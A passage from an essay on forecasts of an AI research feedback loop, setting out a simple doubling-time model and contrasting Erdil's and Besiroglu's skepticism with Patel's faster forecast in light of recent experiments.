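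A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose better software makes AI researchers proportionally more productive, and each doubling of total research effort so far makes the software better by $r$ doublings. Each doubling of software quality then takes

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r = 2$, each takes about 71% as long, so if the first takes a year, a dozen more could follow within two and a half. If $r = 0.5$, each takes twice as long as the last and the explosion fizzles out. Erdil thinks the available evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in a runaway loop.

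Erdil has also argued that intelligence is only one of the things that have to change. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines. If much of what AI needs to learn exists only in factories, hospitals and markets, it can't learn it by thinking faster about what people have already written.

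The experiments so far support Patel on how quickly AI can work through well-defined problems, and Erdil on how much AI still lacks when it has to invent a method. In Owen and Bye's experiment, even the better of two strong models fell far short of a recent human method. Patel's forecast can be right only if that gap closes soon.
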